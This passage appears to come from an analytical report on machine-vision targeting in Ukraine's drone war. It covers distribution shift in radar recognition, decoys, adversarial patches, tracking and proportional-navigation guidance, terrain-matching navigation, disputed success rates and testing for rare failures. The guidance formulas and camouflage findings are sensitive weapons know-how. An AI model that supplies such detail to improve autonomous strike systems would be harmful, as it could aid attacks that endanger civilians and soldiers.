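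But the background explains only part of the drop. The vehicle-only network's score also fell, from 94.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent. One reason may be that its images still contained a lot of ground. Each was a square 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle's box was about 45 pixels wide, so roughly two-thirds of the image lay outside the box. The vehicles may also look different to radar among buildings and trees, and the study cannot separate these two causes.

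The blanked square may also have left part of a tall vehicle's radar shadow visible. At a viewing angle of 15 degrees, a truck three metres tall casts a shadow about 11 m long, but a square of 80 pixels reaches only about 5 or 6 m from its centre at the resolution Zhou and colleagues list for the collection. A shadow can reveal a lot about a vehicle's shape. Shadows are unlikely to account for most of the 63.3 per cent, though, because they would also have been present in the new scenes, where background-only accuracy was just 6.9 per cent.

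Another reason the scores on familiar scenes are probably too high is that the official split of ATRNet-STAR assigns images to training and testing at random. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in both sets. The network may therefore have recognised a patch of ground it had already seen. The 22.8 per cent figure is more relevant to anyone planning to use such software somewhere new.

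A model with broader experience of radar also did poorly on new scenes in two sets of tests. Shaya repeated the earlier tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large model trained on general data before engineers adapt it to a task) whose training had included about 180,000 radar images. It matched ConvNeXt on whole MSTAR images but scored higher with the vehicle erased, at 79.2 per cent. On new scenes it reached only 16.8 per cent. This does not show that radar foundation models are worse, because in the benchmark's own tests, where both networks were trained differently from Shaya's, SARATR-X was slightly ahead, at 19.5 per cent against 16.5.

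Shaya, the sole author, used one main network and one foundation model. Each image contained one vehicle, so the study tested whether a system could name a vehicle, not whether it could find one in a wide area. The vehicles in the scene-change test were civilian, and MSTAR's military vehicles all stood in a single grass field. The study also used radar images, while most small attack drones carry cameras. The code is public, so other researchers can check the numbers. The size of the drop with military vehicles and ordinary cameras will remain unknown until someone repeats the scene test with them.

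### New angles and missing vehicles

A vehicle can become unfamiliar to a network when the aircraft's radar images it from a different height. Shaya tested this by varying the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down. ATRNet-STAR has images taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on each of the 14 possible combinations that left out at least one angle, then tested them on the missing angles. Every network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles they came from.

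Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. More training angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. In tests at 45 degrees, accuracy was 71.0 per cent after training at 30 degrees alone, and 63.9 per cent when the same number of images was split between 15 and 30 degrees. Extra angles might well help with a much larger dataset, but Shaya did not test this.

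Armies are more likely to have an image library with gaps, such as plenty of images of common trucks from every angle but only a few of a rare missile launcher. Shaya simulated this by giving the network images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and the other ten from only one, then testing it on the angle missing for those ten.

Surprisingly, including images of the other 30 types at the new angle made the network much worse at recognising the ten types that lacked them. At a gap of 45 degrees, its accuracy on the ten was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when every type lacked the angle. It mislabelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30 better-documented types. The network had apparently learned to use the angle as a shortcut, treating an image from there as one of the vehicles it had seen from that angle.

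The 30 complete types scored 68.6 per cent in the same test. An operator who saw mostly those vehicles would think the software worked fairly well, and would have no warning that it was misidentifying a rare launcher as a common truck.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add software that recognises when an image is unlike the training data. Some methods treat a low top score from the model as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Others measure how far the image lies from the training examples. A third approach trains a network to reconstruct familiar images and flags images that the network reconstructs poorly.

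A low-score test would not have caught the Air Force program's errors, since its confidence scores were high. The other methods do not depend on the classifier's confidence, but they need correctly labeled training data. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 detection methods became clearly less reliable when some training labels were wrong. Many of them could not distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that the classifier had misclassified. Combat footage labeled in a hurry is likely to have some wrong labels.

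False alarms are also a problem. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify an acceptable false-positive rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector. Even a false-positive rate of 5 per cent produces a false flag about every 1.7 seconds at 12 frames a second. Combining evidence from several frames would remove only some of these flags.

Shaya proposes a simpler check for viewing angles. The aircraft can measure the angle of its radar, so software can compare that angle with those in the library and refer the image to an analyst if the closest example of any candidate vehicle differs too much. This doesn't require a better network, but it works only for changes the aircraft can measure, which exclude new paint on enemy vehicles.

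A flag is also useful only if the system can respond to it sensibly. A reconnaissance drone can refer the case to a person, but an attack drone that has lost its link can only hold fire or attack despite the risk. Holding fire protects both civilians and enemy soldiers in unfamiliar vehicles.

### Decoys and disguises

An enemy who knows this can choose the shift. Ordinary tests estimate a model's average error across typical images. An opponent instead looks through the set *D* of disguises it can afford for the one that causes the most errors:

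max over *d* in *D* of E[error(*x*, *d*)],

where E is the average over the vehicles and views that the disguise has to work for. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time on average may fail almost completely against one disguise, and the opponent can put that one on every truck.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about eight US Marines who tested a robot from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. The Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to train its software to detect people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

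The software had been trained to recognize people walking, and none of the Marines were walking. A DARPA official told Scharre the story, and there are no published data. Scharre cautioned in 2023 that the test did not reflect that year's technology. Training on somersaults and boxes would presumably have fixed those particular failures, but the Marines came up with these tactics in only a day, without knowing how the software worked.

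Camouflage causes false negatives and decoys cause false positives. Decoys also fool people. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, from early 2024, reports that fake Ukrainian rocket launchers and radars routinely tricked Russian drone operators into wasting ammunition. It says machine vision is even easier to deceive but gives no measurements.

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of real launchers and mistakes 80 per cent of decoys for them. If an army has 10 launchers and puts out 30 decoys, the detector flags 9 launchers and 24 decoys, so 73 per cent of the resulting strikes hit decoys. Training the detector on more photographs of real launchers would not help much, because it is responding to features that the decoys are built to copy.

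A second type of sensor can help. Paint that changes a truck's colour does not cool its engine, and a wooden launcher may look wrong to radar. But the designers must decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera finds 90 per cent of targets and falsely flags 2 per cent of other objects, while a thermal sensor finds 80 per cent and falsely flags 3 per cent. If their errors are independent, the two rules give:

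| Rule | Targets found | Other objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 72% | 0.06% |
| Either sensor is enough | 98% | 4.9% |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes decoys harder to build, but a real vehicle can then escape by hiding from just one of them. If a detection by either sensor is enough, vehicles are harder to hide but decoys are easier to build. The sensors' errors are also not fully independent, since a thick enough roof blocks both. Zhou and colleagues list camouflage, partial concealment and deliberate interference among the conditions that make radar recognition difficult. A second sensor also adds cost and weight.

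### Printed patterns

Researchers have also designed patterns to lower a detector's score. These adversarial patterns can look like meaningless blotches to a person. They are often very effective when pasted into digital images, but an army would have to print them, attach them to vehicles and rely on them in changing light and from unknown angles.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results for printed patterns on three real cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 m up. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. Strips on the ground around the car had worked better than a roof pattern in digital tests, but they worked less well in print, probably because small changes in viewpoint altered how the strips lined up with the car.

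These results call for some caution. The paper's table of physical results cites a 2022 study, so the measurements may be older than the paper. The designers had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. A car can also still be detected when confidence falls. If the normal score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, a fall to 75 per cent of normal gives 0.675, which is still above the threshold.

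The printed tests also compared patterned cars only with bare ones, so some of the effect may come from covering the roof at all. In the digital tests, a random roof pattern cut average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and the designed one cut it to 6 per cent. The random pattern was therefore enough to produce most of the drop, although the designed pattern reduced confidence scores more than twice as much.

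In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each designed pattern in simulation with another object of the same size, to separate the effect of the design from the effect of an object being present. The presence of an object accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against four detectors, and the design never added more than 2.6 percentage points.

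They then printed a pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that imitated flight at 19 to 63 m. The pattern failed in all 21 trials, but this does not prove that it never works. If *p* is the true success rate, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹, which is 5 per cent when *p* is 13.3 per cent. The success rate in their simulation, 12.1 per cent, is below that limit, so 21 trials were too few to show whether printing weakened the pattern.

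Part of the difficulty is that one pattern has to work on every vehicle and from every height. Shrestha and colleagues found that a pattern fitted to a single simulated picture made a model that outlines vehicles lose 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern, while a general-purpose pattern made it lose 6.5 per cent. Other recent evidence is also limited by scale, since the real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 model cars.

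Distance makes printed patterns even less promising against attack drones. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the success rate against one outlining model fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 m to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 m. A drone diving at 200 km/h covers the last 30 m in about half a second, long after it has picked its target. At 1 km, a roof pattern 1.2 m wide would cover about three pixels in the wide-angle camera described earlier, too few to show its details. A reconnaissance drone with a zoom lens would capture more of the pattern and might be easier to fool.

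### Paint and retraining

Russian forces have used much simpler patterns. *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 article by Chapple for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), described Russian vehicles painted in bold stripes like the dazzle camouflage on First World War ships. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may work better than many people realise, because the vehicles no longer resemble the classifier's training images. Nobody has published a count of how many striped and plain trucks the drones missed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

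Aircraft have received similar treatment. After Operation Spiderweb, Russian forces repainted their planes and put tyres on them, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press. The aim was to make each plane look less like the image stored in a drone. RFE/RL's *The Coverup* describes satellite images of air bases across Russia and Crimea where Moscow has also changed how it houses aircraft, giving them more solid protection. Shelters cost more than paint, but they hide aircraft even from drones with updated software.

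Some targets are harder to disguise, or their owners have not tried to disguise them. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Recognition software may therefore work well enough on the first day of a war but become less useful as the enemy adapts.

Developers can adapt too, by retraining on images of the new disguise, so Humphreys expects any particular paint job to work only briefly. Bold stripes may even help the drone identify military trucks, since few civilian trucks have them.

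How well retraining works depends on whether the developers or the enemy adapt faster. Suppose developers need 10 days to collect footage of a new paint pattern, label it, retrain the model and update the drones. If the enemy changes its paint every 30 days, the software is out of date a third of the time. If the enemy changes it every 10 days, the software is always out of date, unless the new paint resembles a pattern the model was already trained on.

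Ukraine's drones record terabytes of video a day, and its Delta system gives developers an integrated source of data that Russia still lacks, according to Stepanenko. But the quality of the footage varies, and experts told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling it can be among the most expensive and slowest parts of the work. The labelled data is also biased, because people can label only the vehicles they notice, so the best-hidden ones never enter the training set.

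Retraining on whatever data arrives first may also make a model worse at recognising vehicles missing from that data. In Shaya's missing-vehicle test, adding images of 30 vehicle types from a new angle made the network worse at recognising the ten types without such images. The same could happen with weather. If footage from the first week of snow shows hundreds of supply trucks and no air-defence vehicles, a model retrained on it may start to label every vehicle in the snow as a truck.

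## Guidance after the radio link is lost

Recognition software matters most when a drone's pilot loses the video feed. The most common small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching live video from an onboard camera. One radio link carries the video to the pilot, and another carries the pilot's commands to the drone. Without these links, an ordinary FPV drone crashes or drifts off course.

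Jammers break the link by broadcasting noise on its frequencies. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance. If the antennas are alike, the ratio of noise to command signal at the drone is

noise / signal = (*P*ⱼ / *P*ₚ) × (*d*ₚ / *d*ⱼ)²,

where *P*ⱼ and *P*ₚ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₚ are their distances from the drone. Suppose the pilot is 10 km away and a jammer of equal power sits on a truck 250 m ahead. The noise is then 1,600 times stronger than the command. A drone attacking a protected vehicle is therefore most likely to lose its pilot in the last few seconds.

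Pilots also lose drones when hills or buildings block the signal, especially as a drone descends to attack. Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones too, as Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi of the Unmanned Systems Forces acknowledged to CSIS. Even a working link can delay signals by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 m.

Fibre-optic drones are an alternative to autonomy. Each one unrolls a thin cable that carries video and commands and that jammers cannot affect. Both armies turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025 after their machine-vision projects ran into trouble, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The cable adds weight and can snag, but it is simple and lets a human operator watch the target until impact. An army therefore has a reason to buy onboard guidance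 only if it works better than both a cable and a radio link.

### Steering to a marked target

A human pilot starts terminal guidance. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot flies towards the target while the screen shows how strong the jamming is. If the link starts to fail early, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the drone flies the rest of the way itself, though the pilot can still nudge it towards thinner armour if the link holds.

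The software has to find the same target again in every new frame. A simple tracker stores the marked patch of image and compares it with windows of the same size near the target's last position. If *t*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* in the stored patch and *w*ᵢ its brightness in the window, a standard measure of similarity is

*c* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*) / √(Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)² × Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)²),

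where *t̄* and *w̄* are the average brightnesses. A perfect match scores 1, even if a cloud has darkened the whole scene. The tracker moves its box to the window with the highest score.

The target also grows in the image as the drone approaches, doubling in width each time the distance halves, so the tracker has to keep replacing its stored patch. Each replacement can include a little more of the background, and after many replacements the box may have slid off the vehicle. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage does not show why it swerved, but a similar tracking error may have been the cause.

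A controller then turns the position of the box into a steering command. In a frame 640 pixels wide that covers 40 degrees, a box 80 pixels right of centre means that the target is 5 degrees to the right. Steering straight at it works for a parked truck. Against a moving one, the drone would always be turning towards where the truck has just been. Missile designers solved this long ago with proportional navigation, which sets the sideways acceleration to

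*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*,

where *V* is the closing speed, *ω* is the rate at which the direction to the target rotates, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and no turn is needed. With *N* = 3, a closing speed of 30 m/s and a direction that rotates by 2 degrees a second, the drone accelerates sideways at about 3 m/s².

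Even if it flies its last kilometre in radio silence, such a drone is still only semi-autonomous.

### Navigating by camera

Lock-on does not help a drone that loses its link before the pilot finds a target. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia had placed jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, which cut drones off soon after launch. Jammers also block satellite navigation, so a drone crossing this zone needs another way to determine its position.

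One method is visual odometry, in which software tracks features such as bushes and kerbs from frame to frame to work out how far the drone has moved. At first, Skydio's reconnaissance drone could navigate this way only below 30 m, because the camera picked up too few usable features from higher up. Better software and more data raised the ceiling to 300 m. But small errors add up, so a drone that misjudges distance by 1 per cent will be 1 km out after 100 km.

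Terrain matching corrects the error that accumulates in the drone's estimate of its position. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route. In flight, the software uses the drone's height and heading to scale and rotate a camera frame to fit the stored map, then searches around the drone's estimated position for the best match. It then combines the two position estimates, weighting each by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is the estimate's typical error. If the typical error is 100 m for the drone's own estimate and 10 m for the match, the match gets 100 times the weight and the combined error is just under 10 m. The error grows again until the next match.

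In the 1980s, the Tomahawk cruise missile already carried a system that matched camera images to stored ones, according to a November 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Such systems now cost less because a cheap camera and a small computer can do the job. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes them for Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that image matching was "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well", including pressure sensors. An error in measured height makes the software compare images at the wrong scale, and snow can hide the roads it relies on.

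Ukraine now uses both methods together on mid-range drones. According to its defence ministry, cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a chosen grid square, where onboard software takes over. The software navigates by terrain matching, looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on what it recognises and steers the dive. The ministry does not mention an operator approving the marker. If nobody approves it, the drone is selecting a target within the square rather than only finishing an attack that a person ordered.

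Long-range drones can fly much further alone without choosing anything. Their routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints, which take them around air defences and through a 60 km wide strip of jamming along the Russian border. Analysts pick the target beforehand and describe the mission in a 15- to 20-page document. An oil refinery does not move, so the drone only has to reach a fixed location. Even so, CSIS reported in 2025 that operators of the Lyutyi, Ukraine's main drone for refinery attacks, flew the final approach to targets more than 1,250 km away mostly by hand. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how they maintain the link at that distance.

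### What the success rates measure

The best-known figures come from CSIS's 2025 study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews, not from a controlled comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. A hit also meant landing within a "reasonable radius", so the drone would probably strike the tank or trench, but not necessarily where it would destroy it.

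CSIS calls the change a three- to fourfold improvement, but going from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold, while going from 20 to 80 per cent is fourfold. Elsewhere in the study, front-line operators put the success rate at 10–15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions and 30–50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. A rate of 70–80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots, so the software may help novices far more than experts.

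The study also says that armies can now often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone has a chance *p* of success, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, which is 8.3 at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. The drone counts are therefore not separate evidence from the success rates, and the interviewees may have expressed the same estimate in two ways.

A bigger uncertainty is which flights people counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before their pilots find a target, locks on with the other 60 and hits with 45. Its success rate is 75 per cent of lock-ons but 45 per cent of launches. A manufacturer of guidance modules would naturally quote the first number, since the module was not used on the 40 lost flights, but a commander who has to order drones needs the second.

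Other testimony from the same year is much less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and performed only moderately on front-line drones. According to the manufacturer, guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and had trouble following moving ones. These remarks are as anecdotal as the higher figures, but a manufacturer has little to gain from making them.

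The other numbers in circulation mostly measure something else:

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Targets moving at up to 80 km/h | Drone manufacturers, to CSIS | What VGI-9 can strike, not how often it does |
| About 90 cm | CSIS's profile of the ZIR kit | Precision of the guidance, not its success rate |
| Up to 80% | Reports that CSIS repeats | The Lyutyi's share of successful refinery attacks, not the share of its flights that succeed |
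| Up to 200 km | Ukraine's defence ministry, via Euromaidan Press | How far behind the front mid-range drones strike |

The evidence for 2026 is better on adoption than on accuracy. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and to the spring of 2026 for mid-range ones. In 2024, only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered, or about 0.5 per cent, had AI features. The defence ministry also reports a sharp increase in strikes on Russian supply routes, but this could be due as much to the number of new drones as to their guidance.

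Interceptors, which are drones that ram other drones or explode beside them, are even harder to assess. Both sides have models that lock on to a target and pursue it, according to Euromaidan Press' interviews in April 2026, but the interviews included no success rates. Interception is difficult because the target is small and fast. If the two drones close at 100 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 10 m during a software delay of a tenth of a second. However, civilians are seldom in an attack drone's flight path, so a mistake usually loses only the interceptor.

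### Russia's V2U

All of these systems can work with a person choosing the target. Whether anyone has fielded a drone that does everything from search to strike on its own is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* contradicts itself on this point, but it names Russia's V2U as the drone that has come closest to "true end-to-end edge autonomy".

Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the key feature of the V2U, a Russian drone, is "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russian forces were actively using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine. Its computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia board for robots and vision systems.

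The hardware is consistent with this description but doesn't prove it. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that Helsing, Skydio and others also use Jetson boards, and a person can still direct their drones. The V2U has only one satellite-navigation module, which suggests that its designers expected jamming, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* presumes that it navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs. But it also carries a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian operator's SIM card, and Espreso reports that a pilot can use the modem to fly it like any other FPV drone. If a wreck has both a capable computer and a working link, investigators can't tell from the hardware whether the computer or a pilot chose the target.

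The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone, which it does not name, whose computer board, camera and rangefinder resemble the V2U's. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert saw six of these drones flying together, with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six, and no operator had to authorise the strike. At 50 a day, Russia would launch about 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

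The two statements in the CSIS paper can both be true if they refer to different things. In the paper's idea of end-to-end autonomy, a person gives the drone a goal, and the drone plans the route, navigates, finds the target and decides how to strike. Under the US definition, an autonomous weapon system only has to select and engage targets. A V2U that follows a programmed route and then attacks the first truck it recognises would meet the US definition but would not have end-to-end autonomy. The paper would have been clearer if it had not called the V2U "fully autonomous".

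The Ukrainian developers who spoke in April 2026 were also closer to this position than was the headline of the article quoting them, that killer robots did not exist yet. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for the National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. His colleague "Jack" said that systems that search, identify, decide and engage without supervision were still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale, but neither developer claimed that such a drone had never flown.

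### Zaporizhzhia and after

The strongest evidence so far comes from a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed three people on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza (2026) summarised its findings. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap Russian type, and carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. A group of about six, including the one that killed the three civilians, transmitted no radio signals. The investigators found Jetson Orin computers on board. One was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its stored terrain images and the code listing what the drone had been trained to attack.

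This is better evidence than anything published on the V2U, because a drone without an antenna cannot take orders by radio. A pilot could have flown it through a fibre-optic cable, although Meduza's summary mentions none and a piloted drone would have little need for stored terrain images. The evidence is also limited because the findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the two wrecks that reporters photographed were not the drone that killed the three people. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) rightly says only that the strike may be Russia's first with targeting done entirely by onboard AI.

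How much the drone decided is also debatable. Operators sent it to a specific petrol station, where its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was to pick the exact target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). One petrol station is at least as specific as the formation of military tanks that the US directive accepts as a target group. If the software could attack only propane tanks at that station, it was choosing an aim point on a target that people had selected. If it would have attacked similar propane tanks behind a house after drifting off course, it was selecting targets itself. The published findings do not establish which was the case.

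The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it. Better recognition software would not have prevented this, because the failure was in flying to the target.

Ukraine has experimented as well. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched on a "Terminator" mode that attacked any target it found in a set area. Piloted drones sent later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, InternetUA reported in June 2026. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) places the test near Bakhmut. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* says it took place about two years earlier and did not involve Kokhanovskyi's present company, though he says he knows of it at first hand. The account is credible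 evidence that someone tried such an attack, but it does not establish how well the attack worked, because soldiers found dead near the front line could have died from other causes.

Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since said Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths as of August. In October, soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* said people still decided whether to attack.

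The extra storage in Russian attack drones is weak evidence that they run many more neural networks, because it may well contain maps. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky who thinks Ukraine has fallen behind, drew that inference in remarks quoted by Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, in September 2026. He said one Russian attack drone used to carry 128 gigabytes of storage and similar ones now carry 2 to 4 terabytes. A small recognition network takes up tens of megabytes, whereas uncompressed satellite imagery at half a metre per pixel takes about 12 megabytes per square kilometre. The old drive could hold imagery of about 10,000 square kilometres, and a 2-terabyte drive about 170,000. Larger maps would let a drone navigate over more of Ukraine but would not help it distinguish soldiers from civilians.

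### The binding limit

Cost does little to limit terminal guidance at a target that a person has marked. Let *c* be the price of a drone without guidance, *m* the price of the guidance module and *p* the success rate without it. The module reduces the cost per hit if the new success rate exceeds *p*(1 + *m*/*c*). For a $500 drone that succeeds 15 per cent of the time, a $100 module pays for itself at a success rate of 18 per cent and a $400 computer at 27 per cent. Gains of that size are possible even according to the sceptical accounts. Rules do not prevent this use either, because a person still chooses the target. Unreliable tracking held the technology back, but the technology's spread since 2025 suggests that tracking is now much less of an obstacle.

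Search-to-strike drones face a harder problem near the front, where the two armies are close together and use similar vehicles. According to RT, a Russian state outlet, Beskrestnov says that Russian software can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. Someone carrying a rifle is probably a soldier, but could belong to either army. A drone that attacks armed people in a given square is therefore as dangerous to a friendly patrol as to an enemy one, unless its commander is certain where every patrol is. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of such weapons if false positives could cause friendly fire. This fear stems from poor reliability and would fade if the software could tell the sides apart.

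There are few friendly troops to hit deep in enemy territory, which is probably one reason the reported tests are in Crimea and Zaporizhzhia. Civilians are the people most at risk from a mistake there. Russia's use of Molniyas against a city suggests that neither the risk to civilians nor imperfect navigation deterred it. In 2025 Ukraine had no law or formal policy defining autonomous weapons, so its practice of leaving the decision to people depends on commanders' judgement and their reading of the law of war. That practice has more effect in the rear, where an autonomous drone might already destroy enough trucks to be worth launching, than at the front, where few commanders would trust one anyway.

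Reliability is therefore the main limit on drones that search for and strike targets on their own, especially reliability in telling friend from enemy and soldier from civilian. This limits how many an army can usefully deploy, but an army willing to accept the errors can still launch a few dozen a day.

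## Testing and predicting how an autonomous weapon will behave

If unreliability is what holds back drones that search and strike on their own, an army needs to measure it before launch. Test flights are the obvious way to do this, and they are good at exposing frequent faults but much worse at exposing a mistake that happens once in 10,000 flights, or only in conditions the testers did not think of.

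### Accuracy, reliability and predictability

Accuracy is how often a machine is right, reliability is how consistently it performs under stated conditions, and predictability is whether its users can foresee what it will do.

A weapon can be reliable, predictable or accurate without being all three. A classifier that labels every ambulance as a troop carrier is reliable, in the sense that it behaves consistently, but inaccurate about ambulances. If its operators know about the fault, it is also predictable, and they can keep the weapon away from roads that ambulances use. A more accurate classifier that makes scattered, inexplicable errors may be harder to use safely because operators don't know where to avoid using it.

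Predictability also depends on the user. The engineer who wrote the software may foresee a response that surprises a tired operator, so testing the machine alone cannot measure predictability. Testers would have to describe situations to ordinary operators, ask what the weapon will do in each, and compare their answers with what the weapon actually does.

### Counting rare failures

Suppose a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

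(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and each failure increases the number of trials needed.

| Failures observed | Trials needed for a bound of 1% | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
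|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

If each trial destroyed a €5,000 drone, 30,000 trials would cost €150 million. Testers can save most of the drones by breaking off each attack before impact, but then they learn nothing about the last seconds of flight.

Passing every test is also weak evidence that a weapon has no rare faults. A drone that makes a serious mistake on one flight in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 test flights without making one. If an army then launched 1,500 of these drones a month, it would have one or two serious mistakes each month.

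### When combat differs from the test range

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials, and trials on a test range seldom are. Thirty flights past the same trucks on the same sunny afternoon resemble one another. If testers fly *m* trials a day and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials on one day, *n* trials are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 300 trials over ten days and *ρ* = 0.5, that is about 19, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent.

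The rule also requires the trials to resemble combat. If a share *s* of combat flights takes place in conditions missing from the tests, the failure rate in combat is

(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*,

where *q* is the failure rate in the missing conditions. Suppose 30,000 clean trials have shown that *p* is below 1 in 10,000. If 5 per cent of combat flights meet something new, such as snow or an unfamiliar jammer, and the drone fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 2.5 per cent. More trials on the same range would not reveal this, because the problem lies in distribution shift and not in the size of the sample.

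Safety engineers address this problem by specifying the conditions their evidence covers. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe within a defined set of conditions called its operational design domain. The argument doesn't apply outside that domain, so the system has to keep checking during use that it is still inside. Keeping a weapon within its domain is harder than keeping a warehouse robot within its own, because a commander can't control a battlefield the way an owner can control a warehouse.

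Even ordinary differences between videos can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a classifier on 289 images of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that it named the type of vehicle correctly in 81 per cent of images from the first video, 45 per cent from the second, which was of poor quality, and 88 per cent from the third. Pooling the images gives a score of about 78 per cent, which would hide the classifier's errors on most images from the second video. The classifier was a general-purpose model without extra training on military vehicles, so these scores do not describe any weapon in service.

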